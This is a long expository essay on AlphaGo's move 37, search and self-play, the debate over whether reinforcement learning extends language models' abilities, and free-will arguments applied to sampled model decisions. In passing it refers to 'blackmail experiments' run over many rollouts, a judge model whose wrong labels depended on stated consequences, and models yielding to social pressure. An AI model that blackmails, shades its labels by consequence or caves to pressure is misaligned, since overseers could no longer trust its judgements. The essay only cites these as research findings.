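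At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. One commentator thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer it. AlphaGo won the game, and later the match by four games to one.

### What had a chance of 1 in 10,000

After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations for the move, which project leader David Silver looked up in the control room after the game. AlphaGo estimates how likely a human player is to choose each possible move and uses these estimates to decide which moves to examine.

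The figure is therefore a neural network's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, not the chance that AlphaGo would play it or a count from game records. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later web page, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 "chance of being used" without mentioning humans, which blurs the distinction. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the network, trained on about 30 million positions from an online Go server. Its first choice matched the human's move in 57 percent of new positions, which is a good result but doesn't show how accurate the network is about very rare moves. Google gave the same round number for a brilliant move by Lee in the fourth game, so it is probably best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, about 325 points on the board were free at move 37,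 so the network gave this move about one-thirtieth of the probability it would have had if the point were picked at random.

### How an unlikely move can win the search

The 2016 paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee was similar, with larger networks and some changes to training.

AlphaGo combines three learned parts. A policy network gives each move a prior, the estimated probability that a human would play it. A value network estimates the result of the game from a given position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A third, much faster network plays rollouts, in which it completes the game from a given position with random moves.

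The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves, always choosing the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, a is the move and P is the prior. N is the number of earlier simulations that tried a move, so the sum is the number of simulations that passed through the position. Q is the average result of the simulations that tried move a, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout and uses this average to update Q for every move along the line.

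The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is proportional to the prior, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Suppose that c is 1, that a familiar move A has a prior of 0.6 and an odd move B has a prior of 0.1, and that the rest is spread thinly over many other moves. An untried move has a Q of zero. The first simulation tries A and returns 0.10. The next four go as follows, with each score written as Q plus the bonus:

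| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | A | −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.10 + 0.28 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.14 = 0.14 | A | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.20 + 0.26 = 0.06 | 0 + 0.17 = 0.17 | B | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | B | 0.30 |

The search tries A in the first three simulations because of its prior, but A's results are poor, and B's bonus grows until the search tries B. B's good result then keeps it ahead of A. If B's results stay near 0.35, it has more visits than A after seven simulations. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because this choice depends less on a few lucky results than choosing the highest average would.

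The search takes much longer to try a move with a prior of 0.0001. With the constant of 5 that DeepMind used against Fan Hui, the score of an untried move with this prior is 0.0005 times the square root of the number of simulations. If the familiar moves average 0.1, the search needs at least 40,000 simulations before it tries the rare move once. At the speed the paper reports for an empty board, forty processor threads could play that many rollouts in about a second. The prior used in the search may have differed somewhat from the published figure, because the 2015 version first adjusted the network's output with a temperature of 0.67.

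### Why this move and not a human one

By the interventionist test, the search was a cause of AlphaGo's move 37, since without it AlphaGo would almost certainly have played a different move. The policy network gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a program that drew its moves at random from the network's probabilities would rarely have played it. A program that always took the network's first choice could not have played it, because the most probable of 325 moves must have a probability of at least 1 in 325. AlphaGo played the move because the results of its simulations outweighed the low prior probability. Imitation of human games therefore does not explain why it chose move 37 over a more usual move.

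The search also accounts for much of AlphaGo's general strength. Silver and colleagues compared versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games. The full program on one machine was rated 2,890, and the policy network alone was rated 1,517. The program was rated 2,177 when it used search without rollouts, and 2,416 when it used search without the value network.

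However, the simulations could favour the move only because the networks that evaluated them had learned something about Go. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable* (2017), an essay on a personal blog, attributes the move's high score to the value network, which learned from AlphaGo's games against itself, because the rollout network imitates humans, who would not have played the move. This is plausible but doesn't follow, since a rollout begins after the move is on the board, and a player who would never have thought of a move may still win from the position it creates. To find out which evaluation mattered, DeepMind would have to rerun the search with one of the two switched off.

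AlphaGo's published algorithm takes the highest score at each step, and the final choice involves no draw. The essay says instead that AlphaGo draws moves at random from the policy network, and so concludes that it could easily have played something else even with the same weights. In the published algorithm, chance enters through the rollouts and through a random choice among the eight rotations and reflections of the board each time a network evaluates a position. Most of this randomness averages out. If every rollout ends in 1 or −1, the average of 10,000 rollouts is typically off by no more than about 0.01. A second search would therefore probably have found the same move unless another move was nearly tied with it, and neither Silver nor Google gave that other move's score.

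The essay's point about retraining is stronger, since another version of AlphaGo might never have explored moves of this kind. But some evidence suggests that the move doesn't depend on AlphaGo's particular weights. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyses the game with KataGo, a program by other developers. KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. If programs with different weights choose the same move, a good explanation has to include the board position as well as the machine.

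The search tree explains move 37 better than the fact that the search rated it highest, which is true of nearly every move AlphaGo plays. The tree records which replies the program considered and how each turned out. For one informal game, Silver and colleagues published the continuation that AlphaGo's search had visited most. Fan Hui had played a different reply, but in his commentary he preferred the one from the search. A similar record for move 37 would show what the stone achieves against different replies from Lee. A human player would give the same kind of reason for a move.

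Silver told the reporter that AlphaGo found the move "through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Analysis" is a fair description, but "introspection" is not, because the search examines board positions, not the program's own internal states.

### Training on its own games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind version that started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. One could still argue that the original AlphaGo's search merely refined what it had absorbed from human players, but that explanation can't apply to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

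A single network produces both the priors p and the value v. At every move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records π, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it also records the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a · log p_a

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part makes the value a better forecast of the result, and the second pulls the priors towards the search's own choices. Suppose that a move has a prior of 0.05 but receives 60 percent of the visits. Training raises its prior towards 0.6, so the next search starts by taking the move seriously and can spend its simulations looking further ahead. What the program needed a search to find in one game becomes its first guess in later ones.

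After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Search during play remained important. In a larger version trained for 40 days, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A later program, AlphaZero, used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.

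In the chain from data to output, D stood for text that people had written before training began. For AlphaGo Zero, the chain becomes a loop:

D_i = games played with weights W_{i−1} and noise U_i

W_i = T(W_{i−1}, D_i)

AlphaGo Zero trains on games from several recent rounds. In each training game, it picks the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, and adds random amounts to the priors so that it tries unusual moves. A chance draw in an early game can therefore become training data and have a lasting effect on the weights.

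Data attribution might trace a move to certain training games, but the program played those games itself. Explaining why it played them that way would lead back through earlier weights, searches and random draws to the random weights at the start. People supplied the rules of Go, the scoring, the network design and the training settings, but no examples of good play. Silver and colleagues report that the program discovered corner sequences that human professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

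As with a language model, once the final weights are given, the training data make no further difference to the move, though they are still one of its causes. But these data are a record of the program's own earlier process, so explaining the move by the data no longer means explaining it by something outside the program. Whether this origin makes the decision more the program's own is a separate question. The search that the program runs now explains why it chooses a move to which its priors give a low probability, while the searches it ran during training explain where those priors came from.

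### Language models trained on their own answers

*What was so great about Move 37*, a forum post, describes how people use the move as shorthand for creative ideas that no human would consider. They often imply that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, has some ingredient that imitation could never replicate. The question has become important for language models because developers train them in a similar way. The model first learns to predict text, which gives what researchers call the base model. It then writes several answers to a problem in mathematics or programming, a checking program decides which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In its simplest form, the rule is

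change in W ∝ z · ∇ log P(answer | problem, W)

where z is the reward. AlphaGo's developers used the same rule in 2016 to improve a policy network through self-play. But AlphaGo Zero learns from a search that usually finds better moves than the network alone, whereas this simple method can only reward answers that the language model happened to produce.

It is therefore disputed whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing outputs more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, then

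pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

An invented example with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse as k grows:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but it has lost a solution that the base model would usually find within a hundred attempts.

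The researchers found this reversal across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models could also already have sampled the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and do not extend beyond it. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

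AlphaGo's developers noticed something similar nine years earlier. After self-play training, their policy network won more than 80 percent of its games against the version that had only imitated humans, but it provided worse priors for the search. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans choose a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search benefits from that range because it can try many moves and discard the bad ones, while a player that gets one attempt does better with a narrow distribution.

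*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims, contrary to the 2025 paper, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems that typically runs from easy to hard. The order might matter when a problem has many steps. Suppose a problem requires ten steps, and the base model gets each step right with a probability of 0.2. It solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts, so a developer who samples a few dozen answers will almost never find a correct one to reward. If the model first practises on problems with one or two steps until it gets each step right with a probability of 0.9, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35 percent of the time. The training has only made existing steps more probable, but the model can now solve a problem that the base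 model would practically never solve.

The use of pass@k is also open to question, because a model with many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. Someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with five options has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 20 guesses. Part of the base models' lead at high k could therefore come from correct answers reached through bad reasoning. This objection is weaker for programming, which the 2025 paper also covers, because a solution usually has to pass a series of tests.

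A more basic difficulty is that softmax gives every possible text some probability, so no answer is ever literally new. Saying that an answer was "already there" is informative only if the number of attempts is limited. Move 37 was already there in AlphaGo's policy network, which would almost certainly have produced it at least once in 50,000 draws. But the network's output did not show that this move was better than the others, and AlphaGo needed its search and evaluations to determine that. In the extreme case, the untrained AlphaGo Zero, picking each move at random from about 250 options, has a chance of about 1 in 10^240 of producing any given series of 100 moves. If training makes such a series common, it seems wrong to deny that the program has acquired an ability.

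AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities in a system that starts with none, so the 2025 result can't be a general law about training by reward. It is evidence about particular language models and the methods developers used at the time. Self-play has at least two advantages over those methods, and a fixed set of mathematics problems provides neither of them. The search supplies better moves to learn from, and the opponent improves along with the program, which acts as a curriculum. To show convincingly that a language model had gained a new ability through reinforcement learning, researchers would need problems that the base model fails even after a very large number of attempts, and they would need to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

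The outcome of the dispute affects what each stage of training explains about a single answer. Suppose the 2025 paper is right about a certain model, and that model solves an equation by a neat substitution. Text that people wrote then explains why the model could produce the substitution at all, while the rewards explain why it now does so in most attempts rather than one in fifty. Random draws during training can also be part of the explanation. If two methods were equally good and equally likely at first, the model may have sampled one of them more often in the early rounds, and the rewards would then have made that one more probable.

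## The same decision run many times: chance and control

A language model that samples the word "approve" could have produced "refuse" from the same prompt and the same weights. Some philosophers think a free human choice must likewise be one that could have gone differently under the same conditions. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Libertarians about free will hold that it exists and that determinism would rule it out. Their critics reply that an undetermined choice would be a matter of chance, and that nobody controls what happens by chance.

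### Alice and the thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, turned this criticism into a thought experiment that philosophers call the rollback argument. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the past determines her choice. After she has chosen, God returns the universe to its exact state just before the choice and lets events run again. Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes van Inwagen's figures, which count the original choice. After a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.

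Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets the argument out in premises, which amount to the following:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the ratio of lies to truths would almost certainly settle at a definite value as the replays continued.
2. If the ratio would settle in this way, lying and telling the truth each had a definite objective probability just before she chose.
3. An act with a definite objective probability just before it happens is not free.

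So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free. The argument does not depend on the source of the indeterminism. Van Inwagen aimed it at theories on which the person, rather than any event in the person's mind, causes a free choice, but it applies to other libertarian theories too.

Most critics deny that having a definite probability makes an act unfree. Buchak instead questions whether the ratio of lies to truths would settle at all. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if each trial has the same fixed probability, and Buchak disputes that Alice's choice must have one. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900 and so on. Her share of lies would then keep swinging between about 9 and 91 percent. Pruss (2022) also counts a share that never settles as a possible result of the replays.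 Buchak concludes that libertarians can accept that chance rules out freedom and still believe in undetermined free acts, provided that free acts have no objective probability.

This defence does not work for a language model, because the model computes its output distribution before the sampler draws, so the probability can be read. If "approve" has a probability of 0.7 and each draw is independent, a thousand reruns will produce it about 700 times, and the count will fall between 672 and 728 about 95% of the time.

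### What a rerun restores

Alice's replays are imaginary, but anyone with a model's weights can rerun its decision. If they restore the random seed, the output is the same every time, except when rounding errors change a word, which can happen even at temperature zero. If they draw new random numbers, they get a spread of outputs.

In van Inwagen's thought experiment, God restores the entire state of the world before each replay. If a program generates its random numbers from a seed, that state includes the seed, so the model would reply "approve" in all thousand replays. An exact replay of an ordinary seeded model therefore corresponds to the case in which Alice's choice is determined.

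Researchers who generate many rollouts, as in the blackmail experiments, keep the prompt and weights the same but use new random numbers for each run. This is like replaying Alice's choice with some small detail of her brain changed each time. Researchers can learn a good deal about the model from how often each output occurs, but these frequencies don't show that any single output was undetermined. Using new random numbers matches the thought experiment only if they come from a truly random physical process, such as radioactive decay, that happens after the point to which God rewinds.

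A machine's outputs alone don't normally reveal whether its choices are random or follow a fixed sequence. Alan Turing made this point in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a digital computer with a random element, which might be instructed to throw a die and store the result, and noted that a machine whose choices depend on the digits of π produces a similar effect. People sometimes said that a computer with a random element had free will, though Turing would not use the phrase himself. In a 1951 radio talk, he suggested using a roulette wheel or a supply of radium to make a machine appear to have free will, then said that even this was not really necessary.

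Suppose the shop replaced its seeded generator with a lump of radium. Exact replays would now sometimes produce one verdict and sometimes the other, as the libertarian requires, but the model would assess every letter exactly as before. The radium seems unlikely to give the system any control it had lacked.

The proportions also depend on where the runs start. In the earlier example of a damaged lamp, the model approved the refund in 61 percent of runs that started before it wrote "transit" or "storage", and in 95 percent of those that started just after "transit". Libertarians disagree about where in this sequence the indeterminism has to occur.

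### Two agents with the same past

The luck objection requires only one alternative, not a thousand replays. The philosopher Alfred Mele compares an agent in two possible worlds with the same laws and the same past up to the moment of choice. The agent decides differently in each world. The agent's abilities, state of mind and character are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference, and it seems to be just luck that the agent made one decision rather than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the example of someone who decides to steal. According to the objection, if the difference between stealing and not stealing is just luck, this person can't be responsible for the decision. Mele rejects that conclusion.

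Two runs of a seeded refund model don't quite fit the description, because their different seeds explain why one ended in "approve" and the other in "refuse". But the seed has nothing to do with the lamp, the letter or the shop's policy, so the customer who gets "refuse" seems just as unlucky. The complaint about luck therefore applies whenever something unrelated to the reasons for a decision settles the outcome, even if the process is deterministic.

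One reply is that the agent's reasons account for either decision. A desire for money makes stealing more probable and helps to cause it if it happens, while a desire to act rightly does the same for refraining. In the refund case, the crack is a reason to approve, and a missing receipt might be a reason to refuse. But both reasons were present in both runs, so they explain why each verdict was possible, and perhaps why one was more likely, without explaining why a particular run produced one verdict rather than the other.

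Mele himself replies that people's past decisions influence the probabilities of their present ones. An adult may be partly responsible for a 30 percent chance of giving in to temptation because earlier decisions helped produce it. The earliest decisions have no such history, but Mele answers that small children make them and bear only slight responsibility for them. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until that moment that he would take it.

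A language model trained by reinforcement learning has a partly similar history, because the answers it sampled in earlier rounds affected its current probabilities. But those answers became more probable only when a checking program chosen by the developers rewarded them. The comparison would support holding the model responsible only if it already deserved some small credit for its early samples, which is the point in dispute.

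Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they regard as free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody regards as free. A sampled verdict is openly randomised, so to answer Shabo, a libertarian has to identify something in a human decision that the sampler lacks.

### Torn decisions

Robert Kane's theory is the most widely discussed of those that place indeterminism at the moment of choice. It concerns decisions in which a person is torn. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting important to her career sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to reach the meeting. Kane believes that she makes two efforts of will at once, one towards each choice. Competing networks in her brain support these efforts, and each hinders the other, so it is undetermined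 which effort will succeed.

Whichever choice she makes, she makes it for her own reasons and succeeds in something she was trying to do. Kane compares her with a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop. If it breaks, he may well be responsible, even if it was undetermined whether his blow would break it. Kane also allows that people can act freely without being torn, since character can determine a free action, provided earlier undetermined choices helped form that character. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) maintains that this view doesn't reduce free will to chance or luck.

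The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties for Kane's view. It's unclear what it means to try to make one particular choice, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once does not seem rational. More seriously, the man is responsible for the broken table only if he was free when he tried to break it, so Kane must also explain what makes the businesswoman's efforts free. Her earlier choices can't explain the freedom of the first efforts she ever made.

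A sampled verdict most resembles a torn decision when considerations on both sides make "approve" and "refuse" almost equally probable. If one has a probability of 0.99, the draw will rarely change the verdict. The rhyme experiments found something like competing networks, since features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time and suppressing one let the other determine the rhyme. But those experiments don't show that either group of features amounted to an effort.

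The noise also has a different source. Kane holds that the uncertainty arises from the conflict, because each effort obstructs the other. A sampler gets its number from a separate routine, which could have supplied the same number if the letter had been a request for a recipe. This contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because according to The Information Philosopher's *Free Will*, Kane now appeals to quantum and thermal noise that is always present in the brain rather than to individual quantum events behind individual decisions.

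Language models often give reasons after a verdict, which can make a sampled choice look more like the kind Kane describes than it is. Suppose the shop asks for the verdict first and an explanation second. If the sampler draws "refuse", the model will probably cite the missing receipt, and if it draws "approve", the model will probably cite the crack. Either way, the reasons will support the verdict. Kane similarly says that the businesswoman comes to want one option more by choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that her control over the choice depends on what produces it rather than on its effects. The same objection applies to the model's explanation, which comes too late to have guided the draw.

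### Chance among the considerations

Daniel Dennett was a compatibilist, but in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) he proposed a role for chance that he thought libertarians might welcome. He starts with harmless cases. A person answers simple questions by pressing a button or a pedal, and a random process based on radium determines which one to use. Even a physicist who knew everything about the person could not predict whether a finger or a foot would move next, but anyone can predict the answer to "Do fish swim?" Chance inside the person could be equally harmless. A shopper who wants tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans might pick one through a random event in the nervous system, and the purchase would still make sense.

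Much of the noise in a language model's text affects only the wording. The lamp "arrived cracked" in one run and "was cracked on arrival" in another, but the verdict is the same. Dennett notes that libertarians about free will would not be satisfied if chance affected only the manner of an action, because they want it to come before the decision.

Daniel Dennett proposes that, when someone faces an important decision, chance partly determines which considerations come to mind. *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?*, published by The Information Philosopher, quotes his description of "a consideration-generator whose output is to some degree undetermined". In his example, Jones must choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and they lead her to choose Swarthmore. After she has telephoned to accept, she thinks of a seventh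 that would have led her to choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether she would think of it in time, nobody could have predicted her decision with certainty, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a two-stage model because chance first affects which considerations occur to the person, who then judges them without any further element of chance.

Replaying the decision would distinguish this model from Kane's. If God rewound to a moment before Jones began to deliberate, she would sometimes choose Chicago. If he rewound to just after the six considerations had occurred to her, she would choose Swarthmore every time, at least in the pure version of the model. In Kane's model, the businesswoman's choices would still vary even if he rewound to the last moment before she chose.

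Researchers can run this test on a language model. In the study of job candidates, the reasoning had already settled the answer by the time the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no". Chance had entered earlier, for example in whether the model mentioned that a candidate was bilingual. This fits Dennett's account better than Kane's. By contrast, when GPT-3.5 joined the last letters of names, many answers were not settled until the model wrote them.

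Ordinary sampling applies noise to both stages, though. If the verdict in the damaged-lamp example follows directly after "transit" or "storage", 100 runs divide as follows on average:

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| After "transit" | 57 | 3 |
| After "storage" | 4 | 36 |

In 7 runs out of 100, the model draws the verdict that its reasoning made less probable. An operator could remove these cases by still sampling the reasoning but always taking the most probable word for the verdict. The system would then approve 60 requests instead of 61, and every verdict would follow the reasoning. AlphaGo had roughly this design, since its rollouts included random moves but its final choice involved no draw.

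Mele has developed a similar view of human decisions, on which chance may affect which beliefs come to mind. He argues that this leaves people with as much direct control over their decisions as they would have in a deterministic world, because their judgement can still determine what they decide. It also means that nothing outside them guaranteed the decision beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty for libertarians who adopt this view. On this view, people don't control which considerations occur to them, and those considerations then determine their decisions. Libertarians usually hold that a decision is not up to someone if things outside that person's control determine it. A customer who was refused because the model happened to write "storage" could make a similar complaint, even though the chance event came one sentence before the verdict.

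Chance in the first stage can still be useful. Turing thought it probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine, because random choices help in searching for a solution. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can count up from 51 or try numbers at random, and random guessing doesn't require it to remember what it has tried. The only solution is 81, which counting reaches on the 31st attempt, while guessing takes about 150 attempts on average. But Turing had in mind problems with many solutions, where a systematic search may have to check a long run of wrong answers before it reaches the first solution.

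A model can search in the same way by sampling several reasoning traces. If a decisive consideration turns up in 30 percent of traces, a single trace will probably miss it, but ten traces will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. At temperature zero, ten attempts would normally produce the same trace. A fixed series of seeds would work as well as a truly random source such as radium, because the traces only have to differ from one another.

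### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

People who doubt that language models make choices sometimes appeal to the sampler. The most direct recent argument comes from Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning about systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
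2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind constitutes free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

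Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about the dog, and its content means something to the thinker. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet calls the first kind of intentionality intrinsic and the second derived, and he classes the outputs of language models as derived.

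Keshet's argument depends less on sampling than the paper's title suggests, and more on the claim that these systems lack intrinsic intentionality and can't own their actions. He says that randomness introduces indeterminacy and not authorship, which most parties to the dispute would accept. But a model at temperature zero would fail his conditions for agency in the same way, and an agent that met them could presumably use a random number now and then and still be an agent.

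To support this claim, Keshet writes that "Sampling is not used during training". This is true when a model learns to predict existing text, because the procedure always supplies the actual previous words, but it is false of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it has sampled itself. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same question, and the model would learn nothing if those answers were identical. The mistake matters because Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, whose developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. His statement that models learn without generating text autonomously is also wrong for this kind of training.

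Correcting the mistake removes one of Keshet's reasons for saying that a model's competence consists only of patterns in human text, but it doesn't refute him. A thermometer that adjusted itself after every wrong reading would still not understand temperature, and he could say the same of a model that learns from its own samples.

Keshet also holds that language models fail the compatibilist's test, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. In the experiment with models as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 almost stopped giving wrong labels when researchers reversed the stated consequence, so its behaviour depended on a fact that would count as a reason for a person. Keshet could coherently reply that responding to such a fact is different from recognising it as a reason. He would then have to say what evidence could show that a system recognises a reason, since he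 dismisses models' moral arguments as simulation.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, takes the opposite view and sets the temperature to zero so that chance plays no part. Porter attributes a limited, compatibilist form of free will to language models because they adjust their moral judgements to new information. The paper treats a model's change of judgement under social pressure as one sign that it responds to reasons. This is weak evidence for free will, because a model that gave in to whoever pressed it hardest could also pass the test. Still, Porter and Keshet agree that free will does not require randomness.

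### How a deterministic machine could have alternatives

The philosopher Christian List also rejects the idea that an AI system needs random algorithms to be free. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control, so that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. List's test is whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour describes it as meeting these conditions.

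The condition that seems to conflict with determinism is the one about alternatives. If a machine's complete state fixes what it does next, there is only one thing it can do. List agrees, but only for descriptions at the lowest level. Explanations of agents use a coarser level, and many different complete states of the machine fit the same coarse description. If s is a complete state, f the deterministic rule that gives the next one, and σ(s) the coarse description of s, then the possibilities open to an agent in the coarse state m are

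{ σ(f(s)) : σ(s) = m }

Suppose that the refund system's complete state includes its seed:

| Complete state of the machine | Coarse description | Next event |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, weights, seed 41 | Considering a claim with evidence on both sides | Approves |
| Letter, weights, seed 42 | Considering a claim with evidence on both sides | Approves |
| Letter, weights, seed 43 | Considering a claim with evidence on both sides | Refuses |

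Each complete state has exactly one successor, but the coarse state in the middle column has two, so both verdicts are possible at the level of agency. List argues that this is the right level for questions about free will, because explanations in terms of beliefs and goals assume that the agent has options. An agent with options can still be predictable. List dislikes alcohol and never orders it in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he could still order wine.

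List argues that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism. This is his answer to the objection that a coarse enough description creates alternatives for anything, including a thermostat. We can explain a thermostat or a simple chess computer well without mentioning choice. For a sufficiently complex AI system, he thinks, treating it as an agent may be the only practicable way to explain its behaviour.

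The seed is harder to reconcile with List's condition on control. An intentional state makes the difference to an action only if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. If the same beliefs and goals lead to approval with seed 42 and refusal with seed 43, the second requirement fails, so the noise that gives the system alternatives also weakens its control.

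List could say that the relevant state is an intention formed after the weighing. Once the model has written "I will approve this", the verdict follows reliably, so the intention controls the action. But the seed determines which intention the model forms, so the luck objection applies to the intention. List could add that a person's options remain open because the coarse description leaves out details of the brain, some of which may reflect the person's values, whereas a seed doesn't reflect any values.

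List and Keshet disagree less about responsibility than their conclusions suggest. List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Their main disagreement, which more facts about the sampler would not settle, is about what makes something an agent. Keshet thinks an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, whereas List treats successful explanations of a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and goals as good evidence that it is an agent.

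### Computation that nobody can repeat

Only one proposal gives noise a central role, and it comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues focus on rounding errors rather than the seeded draw. These errors vary from run to run and a deep network can amplify them, so no run is exactly repeatable. The researchers compare this with mortality. An ordinary program can always restart from a saved state, so it has nothing to lose, and they suggest that nothing can have value or meaning for it. A process that nobody can repeat might be a basis for agency.

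On the interventionist view of causes, meaning can make a difference even if everything is predetermined, contrary to their claim. If a deterministic model approves a refund for a "cracked" lamp and refuses one for a "scratched" lamp, changing the word changes the result. Their comparison with mortality is also questionable, because an unrepeatable conversation leaves the weights intact, and an operator can copy them or start another conversation a second later.

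Karelin and colleagues propose criteria that their own example may not meet. The system must be irreducibly random and still produce meaningful output that suits the context. The randomness must also have a constructive role, which it lacks if removing it would not affect the system's behaviour. Engineers can largely remove the rounding variation with batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of addition. Some individual replies would change, but there is no evident reason to expect the model to reason less well. The researchers point out that the variation appeared alongside recent gains in performance, which could easily be a coincidence, and they cite work showing that randomness can help models generalise. Neither point shows what would happen if engineers removed the rounding variation from a finished model. Running the same model with and without these kernels on a wide range of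 tasks would be a fair test.

The seeded draw has a clearer constructive role than rounding variation. Without it, a model could not try different answers during reinforcement learning, and repeated attempts at a problem would yield nothing new. But anyone who has recorded the seed can repeat the draw, so this useful noise is not irreducible. Rounding variation is hard to repeat, but it has no demonstrated use. Supporting the link between irrepeatability and agency would require a case in which replacing irreducible noise with a recorded copy made the system worse.

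### Noise before the choice and noise in it

Whether noise helps depends largely on what happens after it. Suppose that the refund model's probabilities are accurate, so that when it gives "approve" 0.7, approval is the right verdict in 70 percent of such cases. A system that always takes the more probable verdict is right 70 percent of the time. One that draws the verdict is right with a probability of

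0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The draw makes the verdict follow the evidence less closely, and a true random source would have the same effect as a seed.

Noise in the reasoning can have the opposite effect if the system compares the results. Suppose each sampled line of reasoning reaches the right verdict 60 percent of the time and the errors are independent. A majority vote among eleven of them is right about 75 percent of the time. If each line were right only 40 percent of the time, the vote would be right about 25 percent of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the weights and the prompt already produce, and the noise only makes the attempts differ.

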